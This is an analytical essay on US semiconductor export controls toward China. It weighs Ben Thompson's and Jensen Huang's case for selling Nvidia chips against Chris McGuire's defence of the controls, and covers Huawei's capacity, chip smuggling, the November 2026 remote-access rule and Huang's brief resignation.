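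China was building such factories anyway, partly to learn how. Thompson estimated that its share of chips at 28 to 45nm had risen from 19% in 2019 to nearly 30% in 2022, and its share of even older chips from 23% to probably over 35%. In 2019 the American shares were 6% and 9%.

Thompson thinks an attack on TSMC becomes more tempting if China can make its own basic chips but can't buy TSMC's advanced ones. China would then lose little if the factories were destroyed, while the US would lose both basic and advanced chips. This is the same logic as the deterrence argument, but it doesn't require any assumptions about AI.

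### What he proposed in February 2025

Thompson said his plan included ideas he found "distasteful, against my principles, and even downright dangerous". He began with the chip ban, which he would lift outright or trade away in a broader agreement with China. Huawei could manufacture at TSMC again. He expected Huawei to keep using SMIC, but to send it fewer orders and feel less urgency about making it succeed. Companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek could buy Nvidia's top chips.

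The second permission is partly meant to offset the first. Huawei would be a much stronger competitor to Nvidia if it had access to TSMC, so Thompson wanted other Chinese companies to have the option of staying with CUDA. He conceded that all this "does, without question, unleash China in terms of AI", which the Biden administration had been trying to prevent.

Thompson would also tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment. SMIC's 7nm process relied almost completely on Western machines, and he thought the existing rules had mostly failed because Washington left generous loopholes for American toolmakers, for whom China is a large market. He wanted to close them and cut off "SMIC and China's other foundries". He accepted that this would give China more reason to develop its own machines and leave Western toolmakers with less money for research.

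Thompson's opposition to selling China chipmaking equipment was a bigger change from his earlier writing than his views on Nvidia's sales. In 2022 he had given good reasons for leaving China's older factories alone. Americans bought huge numbers of products containing their chips, and most equipment makers got around a third of their revenue from China. In 2025 he proposed addressing both problems with government subsidies for trailing-edge factories in the United States, which would replace some of the lost chips and give the equipment makers some new customers. TSMC would lose business to the subsidized factories but gain orders from Huawei.

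For the leading edge he wanted to turn Intel into a real foundry, and his suggestions became steadily more interventionist:

- The government would arrange for Broadcom or Qualcomm to take over Intel's processor business at a nominal price, in return for guaranteed orders to Intel's factories.
- It would subsidize Nvidia chips made at Intel, at a cost of billions of dollars. If Nvidia refused, it would order Intel's own Gaudi AI chips in bulk, put them in public data centers and let companies train models there for free, provided they made everything open source.
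- Chip startups would get heavy subsidies to manufacture at Intel if they shared the basic building blocks of their designs.
- Developers who trained models on American-made chips would get protection from copyright claims, as long as they published their training data.

Thompson rejected a simpler idea then circulating in Washington, that TSMC should run Intel's factories. Two foundries can make similar chips with different layouts, chemicals and machine settings, so TSMC would have to rebuild the plants to use its own process. TSMC's research and newest technology would also remain in Taiwan. The US government took a stake in Intel later in 2025. In a summary on Stratechery's *Chips* page, Thompson called this a "terrible idea" that was also the "least bad" way to make Intel's foundry viable.

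### His reactions to the H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025, after the administration restricted the H20, Thompson wrote that Nvidia would apparently never sell AI chips to China again, "even crappy ones". In August, after the administration reversed that decision, he called Trump's plan to have Nvidia and AMD pay the government for their exports to China "dubious", but said overall policy was "headed in the right direction".

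He was more enthusiastic about the H200. "I agree with the decision," he wrote in December in the summary on Stratechery's *Trade* page, calling it a return to longstanding policy. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes more of that Update, in which Thompson argued that the US had used a "sliding scale" for decades. It kept the newest technology from China but sold older generations, so that American companies earned money for research and China had less reason to build alternatives. In his view, the controls since 2022 had left the US in a "messy middle". They were hurting Nvidia and pushing China to escape American leverage altogether, but they weren't stopping Huawei from building systems that could train large models, if inefficiently.

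The sliding scale is more cautious than Thompson's proposal ten months earlier to sell China the best chips available. White House officials intended to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind, according to Albergotti. The sliding scale may also be harder to return to than Thompson suggested. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had already described the H20 licenses as an attempt to restore the policy before October 2022, and noted that Beijing was now committed to self-reliance.

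Thompson restated his policy proposals in January 2026. He was glad that the administration had "moved on the first point, at least", referring to Nvidia's chip sales to China. He still wanted to give Huawei access to TSMC and ban equipment sales to Chinese foundries.

Thompson has preferred competing to restricting through all these changes. In July 2026 he applied that preference to AI models, writing "Let the frontier labs win by being better" in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Words of wisdom on Chinese AI and our responses* (2026). He wanted the government to loosen cybersecurity restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol and to put American makers of open-weight models on an equal footing with Chinese ones.

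### Huang's case for selling to China

Jensen Huang also wants Nvidia to sell in China, and his argument relies on the same loop between developers and buyers that built up CUDA. He told Stratechery in May 2025 that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. He argued that if American companies can't compete for them, those researchers will build up a Chinese platform, which China will then export.

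In March 2026 Huang explained to Stratechery how the export would happen. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek publish their models openly, so companies in Southeast Asia, Europe and the United States will use those models. If the labs develop them on American technology, American hardware elsewhere will be ready to run them. Huang called this probably the most important geopolitical question for the American technology industry. He divides AI into five layers (power, chips, infrastructure, models and applications) and thinks Washington has hurt the other layers by concentrating on models.

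He also told Thompson in 2025 that the H20 restriction had made Nvidia write off $5.5 billion of inventory (the final figure was $4.5 billion) and give up $15 billion in sales, which he said would have brought in about $3 billion in taxes. He put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, as much as the whole of Boeing.

These figures show how much money Huang had at stake. His larger argument also serves Nvidia, because the American platform he wants China to use is mostly Nvidia's. The argument may still be right, and Thompson agrees that the US is better off with Nvidia in control than Huawei, but Nvidia's interest is a reason to want evidence from someone else. Andrew Sharp was harsher in an article from November 12, 2026, which he and Thompson listed. He wrote that Huang had spent four years "substituting his own judgment for that of the U.S. government" and that Huang's downfall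 was inevitable.

### Where Thompson and Huang part ways

In 2025, Huang said that Nvidia should be allowed back into China, and Thompson replied, "For the record, I agree with you." Thompson also agreed that Chinese competition was the real long-term threat to CUDA, and said that trying to win by cutting other people off seemed "un-American" to him. In 2026 they shared a dislike of "doomers", Huang's word for people who warn of catastrophe from AI. Huang had been surprised by their influence in Washington and suggested, without naming anyone or giving examples, that some of them were raising money or seeking rules that would protect their companies.

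Thompson attached a condition to his agreement, and Huang didn't address it. Thompson said the US had it "precisely backwards" by limiting chips while giving China "all the chip-making equipment they want", and that chips were also harder to track than machines. He asked whether the equipment makers had simply lobbied better. Huang answered that Nvidia had only a handful of people in Washington, then said that holding other countries back spurs them to do better.

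That reply is awkward for Thompson because, if chip controls drove Huawei and DeepSeek to improve, an equipment ban should do the same for Chinese toolmakers. A ban is also the kind of cutting off that he had called un-American. His first answer is that lithography machines are much harder to copy, because China would have to recreate both ASML and the specialized companies that supply its mirrors and lasers. His second is that he cares more about keeping China dependent on Taiwan than about being consistent, which is roughly what he meant by proposing things against his principles.

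Huang did not mention deterrence in either interview. He would get most of what he wants if Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips and wrote software for them. Thompson also wants Huawei to order directly from TSMC, which would help one of Nvidia's main rivals and let it compete with Nvidia for TSMC's scarce factory space.

Thompson's case for selling chips to China depends on China being willing to buy them. By March 2026, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing was holding them up. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told Thompson he wasn't surprised, because China naturally wanted to develop its own technology. He said that while Nvidia was out of the market, Huawei had had the best year in its history and five or six Chinese AI chip companies had gone public.

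## The case for the controls and the evidence on each side

Defenders of the controls are unimpressed by Huawei's record year. They argue that Beijing will ensure Huawei can sell whatever it makes, but that Huawei can make only a small fraction of the computing power Nvidia ships. Chris McGuire has quantified this argument. He worked on technology and national security at Biden's National Security Council and then at the State Department in the first months of Trump's second term, so he is defending a policy he helped to run.

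### Why defenders want the largest possible lead

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a podcast interview from autumn 2025, McGuire assumed that AI will matter for nearly every part of the economy and of war, and he gave three military examples. American forces can strike almost anywhere within a day partly because they are good at logistics, and AI that automated logistics planning would take away much of that advantage. AI could also find ways past an enemy's computer defenses, or let large groups of drones act together when they lose contact with their operators. These uses require chips to run the models as well as to train them, so a country with a good model but few chips could use it only sparingly.

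Dario Amodei, who compared H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, made a case for the controls based on timing in a January 2025 essay, soon after DeepSeek released R1. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He feared that if China could get that many chips, it would put more of its talent and money into military uses than the US did. If it couldn't, he thought the US and its allies might have such AI to themselves for a time and could use it to extend their lead. He thought this argument still held after DeepSeek, because its savings roughly followed the usual fall in costs and a lab that gets more out of each chip still benefits from having more chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls, as Huang does in ending them.

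Amodei hopes for a lead that Thompson thinks might provoke an attack on Taiwan. They disagree much less about chipmaking equipment than about selling Nvidia's chips to China and letting TSMC make chips for Huawei again. McGuire also wants far tighter limits on chipmaking machines, because Chinese factories that aren't under restrictions can still buy many of them and may pass them on.

### How far Huawei trails Nvidia

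Huawei's best AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which packages two processors together. On paper it was slightly worse than Nvidia's H100, then three years old, and Nvidia's newest chip was about four times as powerful as the 910C. Huawei's published plans included nothing better than the 910C until the end of 2027. McGuire calculated that Nvidia's newest chip would by then be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. He thinks Huawei has stalled because SMIC is stuck at 7nm.

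Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and Bloomberg reported that it planned to make 600,000 in 2026, twice the previous year's production. Nvidia was making about 5 million a year. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 7–8 million chips in 2027 and estimated that Huawei would need about 200 million of its own to match them. He calculated that this would take 11 million wafers a year even if SMIC's factories worked fairly well, while TSMC produces 17 million in total. Gregory Allen had earlier estimated SMIC's 7nm production in the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, or a few hundred thousand a year.

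The calculation is rough. It assumes that both companies make only their best chips, and it compares Huawei, which mostly supplies one country, with Nvidia's worldwide sales. Companies also miss their published plans. But the gap is so large that McGuire's estimate could be off by a factor of five without changing which company is ahead.

McGuire's historical evidence bears more directly on Thompson's proposal. In 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. According to McGuire, after the US cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei produced no new AI chip until 2024, and that one was substantially worse than its rivals. If this is right, Huawei's main problem was manufacturing, which Thompson's proposal would solve.

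### Electricity in place of better chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 supercomputer joins 384 chips, against 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack. Thompson assessed the machine in 2025 and quoted that assessment in "AI on the Ballot", which Thompson and Sharp reprinted. He wrote that it takes far more space and power than Nvidia's, almost certainly costs far more to make, and breaks down more easily, so nobody with a choice would buy it. But he argued that wasting power to get more computing makes sense in China, which has plenty of electricity and few good chips.

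Thompson took this argument further after the November 2026 elections, under the heading "Advantage China". He wrote that American voters were blocking data centers while China could keep building power plants, and that this might become "an insurmountable advantage" once China worked out how to make leading-edge chips.

McGuire had already allowed for machines like the CloudMatrix. When he and his colleagues in government modeled Chinese computing power, they assumed that Huawei could join its chips together with no loss. He said Huawei is limited by how many of these systems it can build, and 600,000 chips would fill only about 1,560 of them. Memory may limit it further, and more electricity doesn't help with a shortage of chips or memory. Huawei was relying on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory, and CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, was struggling to make a recent version.

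Thompson's argument therefore depends on China reaching the leading edge, which both men want to prevent. But he has a good reply to McGuire's ratios, which count the chips made, not the chips running. If moratoriums leave American companies with nowhere to plug in new GPUs, the US lead in usable computing will be smaller than the production figures suggest.

Good Chinese models don't settle whether the controls work. McGuire thought China might keep one lab such as DeepSeek competitive for a year or two by giving it most of the available chips, while the rest of the industry went short of them. A strong model from that lab would then be little evidence of how other Chinese labs were doing. Thompson's evidence is mixed. He had credited the controls with forcing DeepSeek to use its chips more cleverly, but in November 2026 he called Chinese models inefficient and more expensive to serve.

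It is also hard to tell how much of Chinese labs' progress is due to Huawei. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports at its December 3 hearing that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Progress on rented Nvidia chips is evidence that the controls had gaps, but not that China can do without Nvidia.

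### Whether sales would keep China dependent

Thompson's plan depends on Chinese companies buying from Nvidia instead of Huawei. McGuire thinks Beijing can easily prevent this by guaranteeing a buyer for every chip that Chinese companies produce and allowing Nvidia's chips in as a supplement. The sales would add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's orders, and Beijing could shrink Nvidia's share as Huawei's output grew.

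McGuire suspected that Beijing refused the H20 as a bargaining tactic. China seemed to want Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so fear of hidden backdoors couldn't be the whole explanation. He also thought Chinese leaders might overestimate their own industry, since officials have little reason to bring Xi Jinping bad news. Beijing's reluctance over the H200 in 2026 is consistent with either explanation, or with a sincere decision to become self-reliant. Whichever is right, offering China older chips has not so far made it more dependent.

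Huang called the controls "a failure". His best evidence is that Nvidia's market share in China fell from 95% at the start of Biden's term to 50% by May 2025, as *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports. Chinese suppliers clearly gained customers, but suppliers can take half of a market that is short of chips and still produce very little. Nvidia also still had the other half after more than two years of controls.

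Smuggling weakens Huang's case in a different way. Chinese companies wouldn't pay intermediaries for restricted Nvidia chips if they had comfortably moved to Huawei's. Their demand suggests that they still depend heavily on Nvidia's software despite the controls, perhaps because chips kept getting through. Thompson and Huang may be right that a strictly enforced ban would reduce that dependence, but nobody had tried one until November 2026.

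### Whether TSMC deters an attack

China needs TSMC for much more than AI. McGuire said every large Chinese technology company still relies on chips from TSMC, and many cars from BYD, the Chinese electric carmaker, use 4nm driver-assistance chips that SMIC can't make. He thought BYD couldn't operate for long without TSMC. So the controls have removed less of the deterrent to war than Thompson's argument implies. Huawei and the AI companies lost access, but a war would still hurt a large part of Chinese industry.

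McGuire instead wanted the US to use this dependence as leverage, by being ready to threaten BYD's chip supply when China withheld the rare-earth magnets that American carmakers need. This weakens Thompson's argument, because China has less reason to protect a supplier that Washington can take away at any time. Even if the US let Huawei use TSMC again, Beijing would remember the 2020 cutoff and keep funding SMIC's improvement.

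Direct evidence on deterrence would have to come from inside the Chinese leadership, such as records of how it weighs the loss of TSMC against its other reasons for attacking or waiting. Almost none is public. A weaker test would be whether China prepared for war more urgently after the US restricted Huawei in 2020 or the whole country in 2022, but other events in those years could also have affected its preparations. In August 2022, two months before the broad chip controls, China held some of its largest exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island.

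China has not attacked Taiwan since 2022, but one would expect that whether TSMC still deters it, the risk of fighting the US deters it, or its forces aren't ready. Thompson's argument is plausible and would matter enormously if true, but there is very little evidence for or against it.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

SemiAnalysis thinks smuggling has been enormous. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China, not counting the weaker chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. If each GPU accounts for 1.5–2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, that is 750,000 to a million GPUs. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 of its own chips in 2026, so smuggling may have supplied more computing power than a year of Huawei's production.

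The estimate comes from a private database that SemiAnalysis sells, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) published some of the supporting evidence in December, in *No Red Flags*. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan's customs officials record where a shipment goes next, while China's record where the goods were made, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, account for part of the gap. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000–450,000, and AI servers are the only machines SemiAnalysis knows of that are that expensive.

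This is good evidence of a large trade in AI servers, which SemiAnalysis values at $11 billion or more in 2026, but it doesn't identify the buyers or prove that every machine was illegal. It also supports only part of the larger estimate. At the prices Huang gave Thompson for data centers, $11 billion would buy the equipment for about 0.3 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years, other routes and SemiAnalysis' private data. The firm believes the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

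Chinese companies could also use the chips legally by renting Nvidia GPUs in data centers abroad, since the controls covered shipping chips to China but not using them over the internet. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was officially in this business. US officials have been investigating whether it also diverted chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Thompson passed on rumors that it was also serving the Chinese military, but stressed that these were "whispers".

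At the December 3 hearing, Huang said he first heard of the investigation in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed didn't want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centers, and in June 2025 Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list. Huang said Nvidia was still learning from the press about affiliates Megaspeed may have worked with. Even by his account, Nvidia knew little about where a major customer's chips were going.

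The government moved against both routes in November 2026. BIS (2026) announced a rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is odd for an agency that normally writes its own. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes, which took effect on November 19:

- Exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and linked data centers count as one.
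- Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a license, unless the final user is a qualifying American company.

The same rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, which BIS had criticized in 2025 for slighting friendly countries. BIS was now restricting some of those countries too, for one of the reasons the Biden administration had given.

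Companies in the supply chain reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers, reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders, and banks paused related loans. So the government can restrict chips quite effectively by pressuring the few companies that sell them, but chips that have already reached a reseller are much harder to control. Huang said at the hearing that Nvidia had developed software to help locate its chips, but that some customers and countries might not accept it.

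Thompson has a point that a lithography machine is easier to track than a GPU, but equipment controls are evaded too. McGuire said many of Huawei's Ascend processors had come from TSMC illegally, long after the US cut Huawei off. He also expected Chinese companies to hide behind shell companies whenever a rule depends on who owns the buyer. The new rule depends on the buyer's ownership and on what the exporter knows.

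### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports of undisclosed relationships, including one with a Megaspeed executive who US officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Thompson thought the deeper cause was how Nvidia had treated the controls. Washington had come to regard Nvidia as a defense contractor, and Huang hadn't adjusted. Thompson traced the problem to the A800, which Nvidia released right after the 2022 controls. Since then, he wrote, Nvidia had done "the bare minimum to abide by the letter of the law, never the spirit". He suspected it had been just as lax in overseeing its customers in Singapore.

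Andrew Sharp took a similar view in Sharp Text, the column he writes from Washington for Stratechery's subscribers. He also hosts Sharp China, a podcast launched in 2022, with Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism. Thompson has joined them to discuss the controls, including in Sinocism's *A Sharp Tech and Sharp China Crossover on the Chip Ban*, recorded on the day Biden met Xi in November 2023. Sharp criticized Huang for putting his own judgment above the government's. Thompson shares much of Huang's judgment, but one can think the chip ban is bad policy and still expect Nvidia to follow it properly.

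Patel and colleagues went further and said they believed the resignation was directly tied to smuggling and that US intelligence agencies had pushed for him or her to resign. They gave no direct evidence.

On November 18 Thompson wrote that Huang probably wouldn't return, but Huang was back five days later. President Trump had said publicly that he hoped Nvidia would rehire Huang, then called the board, according to *Jensen Huang Reinstated As Nvidia CEO at Behest of President Trump* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% that day. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of Huang, had also predicted that Huang wouldn't return, and admitted underestimating how badly the market would react to his absence.

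In a statement quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang*, the board said it was confident, based on input from senior government officials, that Huang's return posed no national security risk. It also said that independent directors would continue their investigation and that it had set up a committee to oversee export compliance.

Huang's return counts against part of Thompson's explanation. If Washington had forced him out for running a defense contractor badly, the president would be unlikely to want him back within two weeks. But Washington wasn't united. The new export rule took effect while Huang was out and stayed in force when he came back. Mowshowitz expected Nvidia to go back to selling China as many chips as it could, but the reported halt in shipments to Southeast Asia suggests it hasn't so far.

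Huang had long denied that Nvidia's most advanced chips were reaching China, but at the Senate hearing he said he now believed that smuggling was taking place, according to NPR. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That is compatible with Thompson's criticism that Nvidia obeyed the rules as narrowly as it could.

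Huang still argued that Nvidia should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government allows it, which is close to the "sliding scale" that Thompson praised in 2025. Katie Britt, a Republican senator, called this "totally unacceptable". The committee also wants to hear from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the controls, and has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear on December 17.
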